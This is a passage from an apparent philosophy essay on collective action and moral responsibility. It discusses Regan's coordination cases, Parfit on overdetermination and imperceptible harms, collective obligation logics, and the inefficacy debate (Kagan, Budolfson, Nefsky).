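| It would have been worse, and none better was open to them | on one of twin peaks | yes | yes |

When Whiff and Poof both leave their buttons alone, they are on a lower peak. If that outcome were worth 10 instead of 6, they would be on one of twin peaks and would have nothing to regret. Twin peaks are a problem only beforehand, when each agent has to guess which peak the other is heading for.

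If both factories discharge into the robust lake, they are on a slope, because either could have saved the fish by not discharging. Each acted objectively wrongly, so it is not puzzling that they acted wrongly together. In the fragile lake, one discharge is enough to kill the fish. If both factories discharge there, they are in a flat valley, because neither could have saved the fish alone.

The valley is flat only if we ignore the cost of cartage. At the same prices, the fragile lake gives these values:

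| | B discharges | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A discharges | 0 | −1 |
| A holds back | −1 | 8 |

If both factories discharge, the outcome would now be worse if only one stopped but better if both did, as in the case of Whiff and Poof. Parfit makes the same point about voting. If too few people vote to secure the right result, one more voter achieves nothing and wastes a trip, so the outcome is slightly worse.

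This difference matters to an agent who has to choose without knowing what the other will do. In a flat valley, aiming for the best outcome can't make things worse and may make them better, so an act consequentialist should do it if there is any chance that the other will too. On a lower peak, aiming for the best outcome can make things worse. If Whiff thinks Poof will push with probability *p*, pushing has an expected value of 10*p* and not pushing has an expected value of 6(1 − *p*), so Whiff should push if *p* is greater than 3/8. In the fragile lake with cartage, factory A should hold back if the chance that B will hold back is greater than one in ten.

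Parfit's most troubling flat valley involves two men who shoot a victim at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him. In an earlier book, Parfit had argued that each man acted wrongly because together they harmed the victim. In 1988 he called this a mistake. He now held that the two together acted objectively wrongly but neither did so individually, because neither man's shot left the victim worse off than he would have been without it. Parfit thinks we needn't decide whether each man caused the death, because he believes killing is wrong only if it shortens the victim's life.

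Parfit does not mean that the men are innocent. In one of the versions of the case he considers, the timing is a coincidence, and each man means to kill and knows nothing of the other. Each has every reason to think that he is ending a life, so each acts subjectively wrongly, and Parfit sees no injustice in punishing both as murderers. He thinks that if anyone deserves blame at all, it must be for what they intended and tried to do, not for how things turned out. He admits that we often feel otherwise. For example, a man running upstairs because he has left a baby in the bath may think that he does not yet know how badly he has acted.

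In another version, the men agreed beforehand to shoot, and neither would have done so without the other's agreement. The outcome was not yet overdetermined when they agreed. Each man's agreement made it likely that the other would shoot, so agreeing was wrong even if acts are judged only by their consequences.

In the hardest version, the men have no agreement, but each is certain that the other will shoot, as in a firing squad. Parfit says only that the men may deserve blame, depending on motives such as obeying orders or sparing each other responsibility for a death. This seems too weak. A man who shoots someone because another man is about to do so anyway has surely wronged the victim, whatever his motive. Hooker's principle of autonomy can explain why, since shooting someone is incompatible with all the victim's plans, whoever else is shooting. So the verdict that neither man acted objectively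 wrongly depends on judging acts only by the difference they make to the outcome.

### Whether to change the theory

Regan thinks his case reveals a fault in act consequentialism. He wants a moral theory to be adaptable, meaning that the people who satisfy it, however many there are, together produce the best outcome they can, given what everyone else does. Act consequentialism passes this test when only one person satisfies it, but it can fail when two do. A theory that required each person to do his part in the best joint plan would have the opposite fault, because it would tell Whiff to push even when Poof was not going to, and pushing alone would make the outcome worse.

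Regan proves that no theory of the form "do the act that..." can be adaptable. His table shows why, if we assume that an agent can always satisfy the theory, whatever others do. Suppose Poof does not push. If Whiff pushes, the outcome is worth 0, when he could have produced 6 by not pushing. So Whiff must satisfy an adaptable theory by not pushing. The same is true of Poof when Whiff does not push. Both therefore satisfy the theory when neither pushes, but together they produce 6 when they could have produced 10, so the theory is not adaptable.

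An adaptable theory must therefore consider more than acts. Regan's own theory, cooperative utilitarianism, requires each agent to go through five steps:

1. Be ready to join in producing the best outcome with anyone else who is willing.
2. Work out who else is willing and well enough informed to take part.
3. Find out what everyone else is doing, or would do in response.
4. Identify the best plan for the cooperators, given what the others do.
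5. Carry out one's own part of it.

If Whiff and Poof both do this, both push their buttons. If Poof is selfish and won't push, Whiff finds nobody to cooperate with and doesn't push either. They then act the same way, but only Whiff has satisfied the theory, and Regan holds Poof entirely responsible for the failure.

The second step is the difficult one because a cooperator has to identify the other cooperators, who have to identify him as someone who has identified them, and so on without end. Regan replies that this doesn't require infinitely many beliefs. It is enough if the cooperators are properly motivated, understand the basic situation and have no false beliefs about one another. This is plausible for two people with buttons, but much harder to apply to a million taxpayers.

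Peter Singer and others proposed a different change, giving each participant a share of the credit for what a group achieves. Regan shows that this method can lead to bad results. Suppose sixty people out of a hundred can together produce a benefit worth 50, and anyone who stays out can produce a benefit worth 1 on their own. Fifty-nine people have joined, and Jones is deciding whether to be the sixtieth. His share of the credit would be 50/60, which is less than 1, so he stays out and the other 59 achieve nothing. The same method can also lead someone to join a project that already has far more people than it needs.

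Frank Jackson's "Group Morality" (1987) proposed judging a group of acts as right or wrong separately from the individual acts in it. Whiff and Poof had an alternative together that neither had alone, so what they did together could be wrong even though each of them acted rightly. Jackson still thought that valid principles must connect the two kinds of judgement. He accepted that if a group acts rightly, each individual act within the group act is right, but he denied that a wrong group act must include at least one wrong individual act. If acts are right when they produce the best available outcome, both conclusions follow from the definitions given above.

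Parfit says that Jackson's idea can replace the second half of Regan's book with a single sentence, that each of us acts rightly if he produces the best outcome he could, and we act rightly if we produce the best outcome we could. He rejects the objection that what is true of each of us must be true of us together. That holds for some properties, such as age, since we can't be young if each of us is old. But we may be strong together even though each of us is weak, and Parfit thinks rightness is like strength in this respect.

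Parfit denies that the pair can be blameworthy if each member is blameless. He thinks only individuals can deserve blame and only individuals make decisions, even when they decide as members of an organisation. The extra sentence concerns only objective rightness, so it doesn't make anyone blameworthy. He also allows that it may make no sense to treat a group as a moral agent. In that case we can't add the sentence, but we also can't object that the theory gives the group no guidance.

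The extra sentence gives no practical guidance, but Parfit thinks we already have enough. Each agent should choose the act with the greatest expected goodness, which depends on what the other is likely to do. Each man is therefore trying to predict someone who is trying to predict him, but people often solve such problems by picking the option that stands out, as the economist Thomas Schelling explained. In Parfit's example, two rescuers who cannot communicate must choose the same one of three plans. Two would each save ten people and the third would save nine, while a mismatch would save nobody. Both rescuers should choose the third plan, because it stands out as the only one not tied with another. In Regan's table, no other outcome ties with the best one, so both men should push.

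People's expectations can also be wrong. Suppose a joker whom everyone has reason to trust tells each man that the other will not push. So neither pushes, and they lose four units. Parfit blames the joker rather than the theory, since people who ignored such evidence would generally do worse.

Sobel (2010), in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, points out that Regan deals only with fully objective theories, in which agents' beliefs play no role. Parfit's claim that sensible people would manage to coordinate therefore doesn't answer Regan's complaint. Parfit's extra sentence does answer it, provided a theory needn't express all its requirements as requirements on individuals. Hayward, in *Doing Our "Best"?*, goes further than Parfit, arguing that utilitarians should treat reasons for each of us and reasons for us as a team as equally fundamental.

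### The surgeon and the stitcher

In his book *Utopophobia*, David Estlund describes a case in which nobody is misinformed. A patient will die unless a surgeon operates and a second doctor stitches the wound. If the surgeon operates and nobody stitches the wound, the patient will die in agony. If the surgeon doesn't operate, there will be no wound to stitch. Both doctors go golfing, and each would have gone whatever the other did.

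The surgeon was right not to cut, given that nobody was going to stitch the wound, and the stitcher could have done nothing useful without the surgeon. According to act consequentialism, each acted rightly, even though the patient died and the two doctors could have prevented this by acting together. Most people would still think that something has gone morally wrong, beyond the outcome being bad.

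Jackson and Parfit can both say that the doctors acted wrongly together. But this leaves out that neither doctor cared whether the other was available, which seems the worst thing about them. Regan's theory captures this directly, because both doctors fail at its first step, which is to be ready to cooperate. It also gives the right answer if we suppose instead that the surgeon scrubbed up, telephoned the stitcher and went golfing only after hearing him refuse to come. In that case, only the surgeon would have satisfied the theory.

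Parfit could say that each golfer deserves blame for being willing to let the patient die, even though this willingness made no difference. In a note in his draft, he reminds himself to say more about what agents would have done in other circumstances, but he does not work the point out there. He seems to need this addition. With it, he would agree with Regan about the doctors, and their remaining dispute would be whether the doctors' unwillingness breaks a moral requirement or only shows bad character.

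The doctors might plead that they couldn't have saved the patient, since each was determined to play golf. Estlund rejects this kind of excuse using the example of Bill, who cannot bring himself to take out his rubbish. Bill is still required to take it out, because he is able to and lacks only the motivation. The surgeon can still say that he could not have saved the patient without the stitcher, but the two doctors were able to do it together in the same sense that Bill is able to take out his rubbish, and the only obstacle was that they did not want to.

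### What a group ought to do

Logicians have tried to define requirements on groups precisely enough to prove how they relate to requirements on individuals. Tamminga and Hindriks (2019), in *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, extend a logic of agency that John Horty developed in 1996 and 2001. They treat a group as any set of individuals and a group action as a list of what its members do. For a group *G*:

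- action *x* dominates action *y* if, whatever the agents outside *G* do, *x* leads to an outcome at least as good as *y* does, and in at least one case to a better one;
- an action is optimal if no other action open to *G* dominates it;
- *G* ought to see to it that something is true if every optimal action of *G* makes it true, whatever the others do.

An individual counts as a group of one. Tamminga and Hindriks mark each profile as ideal or not ideal, but their definition of dominance only compares values, so we can apply it to Regan's numbers. If Whiff pushes, the outcome is worth 10 if Poof pushes and 0 if he does not. If Whiff does not push, it is worth 0 if Poof pushes and 6 if he does not. Neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal and Whiff has no obligation to push. The same is true of Poof. When we treat the two as a group, nobody is left outside it, so the only optimal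 action is for both to push. The pair therefore ought to see to it that both push, although neither member is individually obligated to push.

Regan's numbers matter here. If we counted only the outcome worth 10 as ideal, pushing would dominate, and each man would have an obligation to push. If we counted both 10 and 6 as ideal, we would have twin peaks, and the pair would have an obligation to avoid a mismatch, but neither man would have an obligation to choose one act over the other. Tamminga and Hindriks use a table with this second pattern to prove their result.

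An individual can also have an obligation that the pair lacks, as in the robust lake example. If we ignore cartage and suppose that only the fish matter, holding back dominates discharging for factory A, so A ought to hold back. But the pair could save the fish just as well by having B hold back instead, so the pair has no obligation to see to it that A does.

Horty's standard is stricter than act consequentialism about flat valleys, because it depends on everything the others might do, not just what they actually do. Without the cost of cartage, holding back dominates discharging in the fragile lake too, so each factory has an obligation to hold back, and the other's waste is no excuse. Not shooting likewise dominates shooting for the two men with guns, so each man violated his obligation even if he was certain that the other would fire. This verdict seems better than Parfit's. But on a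 lower peak neither act dominates, so neither agent is individually at fault even by Horty's standard.

Tamminga and Hindriks conclude that collective obligations, which are requirements on several agents together, are not logically reducible to individual ones. A statement about what a group ought to do is not equivalent to a list of what each member ought to do, even if the group is nothing more than its members.

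Individualists can object that if a pair ought to do something, each member must at least be obliged to do their part. Tamminga and Hindriks agree, but they call these duties member obligations and distinguish them from individual obligations. Suppose Angela and Bob can save a drowning person only by both swimming or both using a motorised dinghy. Angela has no individual obligation to swim, but once they have agreed on a plan to swim, she has a member obligation to do so.

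The plan "either both swim or both take the boat" is useless, because Angela may swim while Bob takes the boat, and each will have done something the plan allows. A plan solves the problem only if it allows every combination of the acts it allows each member. If everyone follows such a plan, the group is bound to meet its obligation. But a group can also meet its obligation without anyone following the plan. If Angela and Bob plan to swim but both take the boat, they still save the person. Tamminga and Hindriks use this to reject Jackson's principle that every act within a right group act is right. But they judge the acts by member obligations, and the principle remains true if we judge them by their results. In *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions*, Tamminga and Duijf examine more generally when plans succeed and how publicly adopting one changes individuals' situation.

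Member obligations belong to individuals, so an individualist may feel that Tamminga and Hindriks have conceded everything that matters. They reply that Angela can work out her part only by starting from what she and Bob ought to do together, so the group's obligation comes first. But I could describe the same reasoning as an individual's: Angela ought to swim because Bob is going to swim and a person is drowning. The strict definition of an individual obligation excludes this, because it requires an act to be best without relying on any prediction about Bob.

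In *An impossibility result on methodological individualism*, Duijf, Tamminga and Van De Putte (2021) give the individualist a richer language, which can express every combination of the actions, omissions, abilities and obligations of finitely many individuals. They prove that it still cannot express the statement that a group of two or more performs a morally admissible group action. This is a strong result about that language, but an individualist could try to add something to it, such as the value of each profile. The values in Regan's table are enough to calculate what the pair ought to do. But these values belong to combinations of acts, so the individualist would have to admit that no list of facts about one agent at a time is enough.

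### Groups that nobody has organised

Angela and Bob could talk and agree on a plan, but strangers often have no plan and no way of making decisions as a group. In 1970, Virginia Held discussed such a case, in which five passengers in a subway carriage watch someone being strangled. As Tamminga and Hindriks report, she held that a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to decide what to do. Joel Feinberg had already argued that the passengers on a train robbed by Jesse James were collectively responsible for not stopping him.

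The usual objection is that only an agent can have an obligation, and five strangers are not an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this doubt to Max Weber and H. D. Lewis. The objection is much weaker against a company or a state, which has procedures for making decisions. *Collectives' and individuals' obligations* (2016) argues that such group agents can have the same kinds of obligations as individuals. This leaves open whether they can also deserve blame.

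Philosophers who take the doubt about strangers seriously have proposed other accounts of strangers' duties. Stephanie Collins thinks each person has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Anne Schwenkenbecher thinks unorganised people can hold a duty jointly when they can together do what is needed. Holly Lawford-Smith wrote in 2012 that groups have obligations that divide into parts for their members, but later argued that it is a mistake to attribute obligations to uncoordinated groups.

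Suppose three of the passengers could safely overpower the strangler, but one alone would be hurt and achieve nothing. If all five stay in their seats, none of them could have improved matters by attacking him alone, but any of them could have stood up and called on the others to help. Collins's approach works well here because it identifies something each passenger ought to do now, and it explains how each could be at fault for the group's failure even though nobody was required to attack alone. A sceptic about group obligations can accept all of this, since calling for help is an individual act that makes a rescue more likely.

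Dividing up the work is harder. If any three of the five could rescue the victim, the requirement to do so does not settle which three should act. In *So What's My Part?*, Schulz treats the step from what we ought to do together to what each of us ought to do as a central problem about collective duties.

Groups that overlap can also have conflicting obligations. In another example from Tamminga and Hindriks, Angela and Bob can save a swimmer by both swimming out, while Bob and Charlotte can save him by both using the dinghy. By the logic's definition, Angela and Bob ought to swim, and Bob and Charlotte ought not to, so Bob cannot do his part in both groups. Tamminga and Hindriks prove that such a conflict can arise only between groups that share a member, and never between a group and a larger one that contains it. All three together ought to save the swimmer but have no obligation to do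 it in a particular way, so Bob would do better to ask what the three of them should do than to choose between the pairs.

The sceptic and the defender of group obligations disagree most clearly when the strangers can't communicate and have good reason to expect nothing from one another. Whiff and Poof are in this position after the joker speaks to them. The defender can say that together they ought to have pushed. The sceptic replies that this "ought" could not have been addressed to anyone, since each man did what his evidence supported. Parfit's distinction allows both to be right. The pair's inaction was objectively wrong because a better combination was open to them, but at the time neither man could have recognised a reason to act differently.

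## Harms to which no single act seems to make a difference

When both factories discharge into the fragile lake, neither can save the fish by stopping alone, because the other's waste is enough to kill them. Many large-scale harms are different: every contribution adds something, but so little that nobody would notice if it were missing. Each contributor can say that stopping would help no one, and if they all reason like this, the harm continues.

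In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each torturer tortures one victim, who is already in mild pain when the day begins. The torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim cannot notice the effect of any single turn, but by the end he is in severe pain.

The torturers then change their method. Each now presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. Once all of them have done this, every switch has turned a thousand times and every victim is in the same severe pain as before. But no torturer has made any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers.

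His other main example, Drops of Water, adapts a case from the philosopher Jonathan Glover. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, intensely thirsty. A thousand altruists each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will be driven to the men. The men will share the water equally, so each altruist's pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Parfit assumes that a man who is going to drink at least a tenth of a pint could not notice so small an addition. If he could, we need only imagine more men and more altruists. The water relieves the men's thirst but does not affect their health, so it has no benefits that they would fail to notice.

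Ordinary life has milder versions. Someone who drives to work instead of taking the bus might delay a thousand other people by two seconds each. The delays add up to more than half an hour, but none of those people would complain about two seconds.

### The inefficacy argument

The torturers could defend themselves as follows:

1. An act is wrong because of its effects on people only if it makes a difference to how well or badly off they are.
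2. No single torturer's act makes a difference to how badly off any victim is.
3. So no single torturer's act is wrong because of its effects.

By the same reasoning, the men's thirst gives no altruist a reason to pour his pint.

The conclusion still allows us to condemn the torturers for something other than the effects of their acts, such as cruelty. Parfit later suggested replacing them with the Harmless Polluters, people in a city like Los Angeles who each fail to repair the device that cleans their car's exhaust. They wish nobody ill, so any objection to their conduct must be about the effects of the fumes.

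Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, distinguishes the physical impact of an act from the harm. Each press certainly raises the voltage, but only the pain matters morally. He then presents the puzzle as four claims that cannot all be true:

- whether an act is wrong depends only on what that act changes, with everyone else's conduct held fixed;
- an act is wrong only if we can expect someone to experience harm because of it;
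- in some cases many acts together cause experienced harm, although adding one more act never does;
- any act that adds to the impact is wrong.

The torturers defend themselves by rejecting the last claim. Anyone who wants to keep that claim must either deny that an act has to make a difference by itself to be wrong, or show that single acts do make a difference.

### Wrong as one of a set

In 1984 Parfit held that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The torturers would cause suffering if enough of them pressed their buttons, and would cause the most if they all did. Each torturer acts wrongly by pressing if he knows this and believes that enough of the others will press. The altruists ought to pour their pints for the corresponding reason.

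This view needs a rule about who belongs to the set. Parfit counts only the smallest group whose acting differently would have prevented the harm. Suppose X tricks me into drinking a poison that will kill me painfully within minutes. Y can save your life only by doing something that kills me at once and painlessly, and he does it. I would have lived if X and Y had both acted differently, but I would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. Without Parfit's restriction, all three could count as harming me together. The smallest group here is X alone, and Y did what he ought to have done.

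The rule does not give a clear answer when there are more contributors than necessary. Suppose that four people standing on a platform are enough to save a hundred miners, and five stand on it. The miners would have died if any two of the five had stayed away, so there are ten smallest groups and no reason to choose one over the others. In such cases, Parfit holds that someone who believes a group is already large enough has no moral reason to join it. An altruist who arrives when the cart is full may keep his pint, because adding it would only make a pint overflow.

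But any of the thousand torturers could use this excuse and say that the group was large enough without him. If one press makes no difference, 999 torturers cause as much suffering as a thousand, so it isn't true that they cause the most when they all press. Spiekermann credits Bart Gruzalski and Michael Otsuka with a similar objection, which is that Parfit assumes both that some set of acts does the most good and that adding or removing one act changes nothing. Parfit saw the difficulty, but said only that his principle would need complicated qualifications.

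Spiekermann prefers to say that an act can be wrong because of what it could cause together with other acts that people might perform. This view would need a limit on which possible acts count, as Nefsky (2023) shows in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* when discussing a related proposal. If everyone in the city walked down my quiet street at once, people would die in the crush, but that possibility gives me no reason to stay at home.

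### The torturer's nephew

By 1988 Parfit had withdrawn the appeal to sets of acts. He had thought we needed it to explain the two shooters and cases like Whiff and Poof, and once he decided we didn't, he had less reason to use it for the torturers. He now preferred to judge each torturer's act by its own effects. In the Bad Old Days a torturer turned one victim's switch a thousand times, whereas a Harmless Torturer turns a thousand victims' switches once each. If every turn adds the same small amount of pain, he inflicts as much pain in total as he did before.

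Parfit supports this with a story about a torturer's innocent nephew. While the torturers are on holiday, the uncle offers him a turn on the machines. The machines are already half primed, as they would be on an ordinary day after half the torturers had pressed their buttons. The uncle tells him not to worry, because lightning has caused a short circuit and nobody else is there.

If the uncle is telling the truth, the nephew would be acting alone. If the uncle is lying, and five hundred torturers came in that morning, the nephew would be joining a group who together cause severe pain. But pressing the button would affect the victims in exactly the same way in both cases, and Parfit thinks the moral objection to it would be the same too. Similarly, if there is already some water in the cart, whether I should add my pint doesn't depend on whether other people poured that water in or rain ran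 in from a gutter.

Many people think that the nephew does nothing wrong. They must then say that the effects of one press on an ordinary day do not make it wrong either, and explain the torturers' guilt by what they do together. The lightning makes this view hard to defend, because the view implies that the nephew needs to know who or what primed the machines before he can tell whether hurting the victims a little more is wrong. It may be worse to press the button alongside other torturers, but not because of what the button does to the victims.

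In notes for an unwritten part of the draft, Parfit raises two further problems for the appeal to sets. First, to decide who belongs to a set, we often have to ask whose acts had small but real effects, so we still have to consider single acts. Second, if we assign each person an equal share of the total harm or benefit, we misjudge any act that adds more or less than the average. If the first few hundred pints do most to relieve the men's thirst, the thousandth pint does less than a thousandth of the good, and the reason to pour it is weaker.

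On this view it makes no difference whether an altruist pours his pint of water into the cart or carries it to one man, if the total benefit is the same. Parfit calls such cases Glover Pairs and recommends using them to correct our feelings. For example, a driver who doesn't mind delaying a thousand people by two seconds can imagine delaying one person by half an hour. People may still deserve different amounts of blame for the two acts. Parfit compares a bomber who knowingly kills civilians from above the clouds with a soldier who kills them with a bayonet. He thinks the soldier's act is no worse but shows a worse character.

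### Whether pain can get worse unnoticed

This assumes that pain can get worse by an amount too small for the sufferer to notice. Some people think this makes no sense, since a pain is only as bad as it feels. Parfit replied in 1984 with a version of the sorites paradox, the ancient puzzle about how a heap can stop being a heap if we remove one grain at a time.

Suppose a hundred altruists have poured their pints, so each wounded man will drink a tenth of a pint. If pain cannot lessen without the sufferer noticing, a man's thirst after 101 pints is at least as bad as it was after 100. The same holds for each further pint, up to a thousand. If "at least as bad as" is transitive, meaning that it carries over from one step to the next, his thirst after a thousand pints is at least as bad as it was after a hundred. A whole pint would then do no more for him than a tenth of a pint, which is absurd.

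Parfit concludes that pain can change imperceptibly. He thinks that a pain's badness depends on how much the person minds it, and that people make small mistakes about their own experiences. Spiekermann gives up transitivity instead. He compares pains with colours, since someone may be unable to tell neighbouring shades in a series apart even though the shades at its ends look different.

The comparison with colours seems to support Parfit. Suppose a victim can't tell setting 500 from setting 501 when he compares them directly, but he can barely tell 500 from 520 and can't tell 501 from 520. He then has evidence that 500 and 501 differ. This does not prove that one hurts more than the other, but it weakens the claim that a difference he fails to notice is no difference.

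Whichever answer we accept, we can't dismiss imperceptible effects altogether. In the Bad Old Days case, each torturer works alone on his own victim, and no single turn of the switch has a noticeable effect. If such effects could never make an act wrong, a torturer could torture his victim all day without doing anything wrong.

### Expected effects

Shelly Kagan's "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011) defends a reply that does not depend on imperceptible pain. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Of every 25 purchases, 24 have no effect on the farm and one triggers an order for 25 birds. A customer who has no idea where the count stands has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is:

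1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken

She should therefore treat her purchase as if the farm were going to rear and kill one more chicken because of it.

The result does not depend on the number 25. Let *h*(*k*) be the harm when *k* people act in a certain way, and let *N* be the largest number who might. One more act adds *h*(*k* + 1) − *h*(*k*), which may be zero for nearly every *k*. But these increases must add up to the whole harm, *h*(*N*) − *h*(0). If someone is equally likely to be at any point in the series, the expected effect of acting is the average:

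(*h*(*N*) − *h*(0)) / *N*

This is true whether the harm grows smoothly, in many steps or all at once.

Parfit reasoned similarly about voting. He put the chance that one vote in a large marginal state decides an American presidential election at about one in a hundred million. There were about two hundred million Americans, so the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate was twice what the average American would gain from that candidate's victory. Voting was therefore worthwhile if this average gain was more than half of what the voter gave up by voting. He also pointed out that nuclear engineers would soon cause a catastrophe if they ignored every one-in-a-million risk, because a nuclear industry has many components that might fail on any day.

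Mark Budolfson objects that customers are not equally likely to be at any point in the series. As Budolfson, in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, mentions in passing, waste and inefficiency in a supply chain act as a buffer. Suppose our butcher throws away unsold birds and changes his order only when sales move a long way from their usual level. To see how much this could matter, count the customer's pleasure in a chicken as 1 and the chicken's suffering as 100:

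| Chance of triggering an order for 25 | Expected number of chickens | Expected suffering | Customer's pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 2,500 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00025 | 0.025 | 1 |

If the customer has good evidence that her chance is below 1 in 2,500, the calculation favours buying the chicken.

*Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post, replies that such evidence is hard to get. Sales would have to be stable or predictable, but campaigns are persuading people to eat less meat, and a customer who is considering giving it up has reason to think that others are too. This reply is stronger because the possible suffering is so much greater than the customer's pleasure. If she is 90% sure that the buffer makes her purchase harmless, but thinks there is a 10% chance that Kagan's odds apply, the expected suffering is still 10,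 which is ten times her pleasure. The buffer therefore excuses her only if she is almost certain that it makes her purchase harmless.

In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky examines a similar argument by Budolfson about climate change. If my drive takes emissions past some dangerous threshold, other drivers would have taken them past it a moment later. John Broome replies that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even a moment's difference could change a storm. Nefsky answers that the difference could as easily make the storm milder as worse, so these chances cancel out. She thinks a better reply to Budolfson is that global emissions may one day peak, and if they peak exactly at a threshold, each drive will have made a lasting difference. She considers this very unlikely, but on the expected-effects view, we should take even a very small chance of a very large harm seriously.

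Nefsky's main objection is that, if the calculation does show that driving is wrong, it has implausible implications for different drivers. Suppose Ms. Lavish drives her large car for fun most Sundays, while Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat, hardly ever travels and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If one of Green's drives produces the same emissions and the same pleasure as one of Lavish's, the calculation gives the same result for both. Either Lavish does nothing wrong or Green does wrong too, and Nefsky finds both conclusions implausible. A defender of the calculation could reply that Lavish acts wrongly far more often, but would still have to criticise Green for driving to her hike.

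Even if every small act has an effect, one agent's choice may make little difference because someone else would otherwise do much the same thing. Venkatesh (2023) discusses this problem, called pre-emption, in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*. In Bernard Williams's example, a chemist called George can take a job in chemical weapons research, and another scientist will take it if he refuses. The job may have enormous effects, but George's taking it has an expected effect of zero. Similarly, if a government caps emissions and lets firms trade permits, another firm may buy the permits that one person's restraint makes available. Venkatesh doubts that such replacement cancels the whole benefit of cutting emissions, but thinks that cutting a tonne probably reduces the total by less than a tonne.

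### Cases without a trigger

Nefsky also denies that every case has a trigger. According to Venkatesh, she thinks a single drop is too little to change how thirsty a man feels. There may be thresholds between more and less severe thirst, but they are vague, so no particular pint takes anyone across one. If so, we can't say that an altruist has a small chance of pouring the pint that matters.

Those who side with Kagan answer with the sorites argument. If *h*(*k* + 1) = *h*(*k*) for every *k*, then *h*(*N*) = *h*(0), and the whole supply of water relieves nobody. Nefsky replies that the sorites is an unsolved paradox for everyone, so it cannot refute one side. We all believe in heaps, yet few of us believe that adding one particular grain turns something into a heap.

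The reply is fair, but to resist the equations, Nefsky has to deny that each amount of water leaves a man with a definite amount of thirst. She may be right, but the pints together take him from agony to comfort, and it would be strange to give each of them no weight just because the boundaries between degrees of thirst are blurred. The expected-effects view seems more plausible here. But Venkatesh notes that Brian Hedden has shown that it fails in cases involving infinities, while Zach Barnett has argued that Nefsky's view may lead to other paradoxes.

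Even if there are always triggers, the expected harm may be too small to outweigh trivial gains. Nefsky imagines the Harmless Torturers with only one victim. If it takes five presses to make a barely noticeable difference, the expected harm of each press is a fifth of that difference. A torturer who gets a pleasant back massage for pressing might then be acting acceptably. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* answers that this depends on how long the pain lasts and how badly off the victim already is, and that if pressing is acceptable, the torturers must be gaining more in total than the victim loses.

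This diagnosis seems right. A thousand massages would have to be worth more than two hundred noticeable increases in one person's pain. Someone who still thinks the torture wrong is objecting to letting many small pleasures outweigh one person's agony. They could make the same objection if a single torturer inflicted all the pain and a thousand spectators enjoyed it.

### Helping without making a difference

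In "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference" (2017), Nefsky proposed that an act can help bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. Fanciullo restates Nefsky's condition in *What Is the Point of Helping?*. An act that could be part of what causes an outcome is non-superfluous, and so could help, if and only if it is possible, when the act is performed, that the outcome will fail to come about at least partly because there are too few acts of that kind.

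A pint of water meets this condition as long as the men could still go thirsty because too few people pour. *The problem of collective impact* (Asker 2023) gives an example that doesn't meet it. Passengers on a sinking ship are bailing out water with buckets, and infallible pumps will start just in time if the passengers fall behind. If the bailing keeps the ship afloat, each bucketful is part of what saves it. But the ship could not have sunk for lack of bailing, so each bucketful is superfluous.

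Fanciullo objects with a series of cases involving machines. In One Mechanism, a machine takes the place of the other altruists. It will release either 9,999 pints of water into the cart or none, and you have the only other pint. Nefsky's condition seems to give you a reason to add your pint, because the men might go thirsty for lack of water. But adding it seems pointless, because the men won't notice it whatever the machine does.

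Nefsky could reply that her condition is about a lack of acts, and a machine does not act. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 machines, each of which may release one pint and is exactly as likely to do so as an altruist. The reply implies that you would have a reason to pour alongside people but not alongside machines, even though your pint and the odds of success are the same. The reply looks even worse if everyone else on earth is in the desert and will die without enough water.

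I think Nefsky should accept that machines count, but she then needs another way to deal with the single machine. She might require the other contributions to be independent of one another, so that the total could fall anywhere between none and enough. But then it becomes harder to see why the pint can't make a difference, since the men's relief would depend on the total.

Asker tests Nefsky's account against the standards she sets for her rivals. A solution should find a reason that minor conveniences cannot outweigh, that applies in all the cases that concern us, and that favours the particular kind of act in question. Asker argues that helping fails all three tests. The difficulty appears when we ask how much water to give. The men may go thirsty partly because people add too few single drops, so a single drop also seems to meet the condition for helping. Nefsky can say that a pint helps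 more than a drop, but her condition is either met or not, so it does not measure how much an act helps.

In her 2023 paper, Nefsky argues, without insisting on this account, that any solution must show how a single act could have some influence on the outcome. She thinks other reasons, such as fairness or taking part in a good cause, can add to this but cannot replace it. She is arguing against Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren, who hold that adding water to the cart makes you a participant in the group that relieves the men, and that this gives you a reason to do it even if your pint changes nothing.

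Nefsky replies with a case in which a contribution is plainly useless. Three walkers meet two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. One walker has five dollars, one has ten and the third has only a quarter. Together the first two can buy three bars, and adding the quarter would not buy another. The quarter would still add to the money in the machine, so Wieland and van Oeveren's test implies that the third walker has a moral reason to put it in, when she clearly has none. And if merely taking part did matter, giving a single drop in Drops of Water would be as good a way to take part as giving a pint, even though the men would stay thirsty if everyone gave only a drop.

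Nefsky also distinguishes open cases from closed ones, in which the outcome is already settled. Suppose a perfectly reliable machine will top up the cart, so the men will get all the water they need whatever the altruists do. The altruists should have less reason to pour than in the original case, and an account that ignores influence on the outcome cannot explain why. Nefsky thinks philosophers have confused the question of why people should avoid harm they could still prevent together with the question of why someone should refuse to be a cause of inevitable harm. She thinks a torturer has some reason not to press even when the full harm is already certain, but that reason answers the second question.

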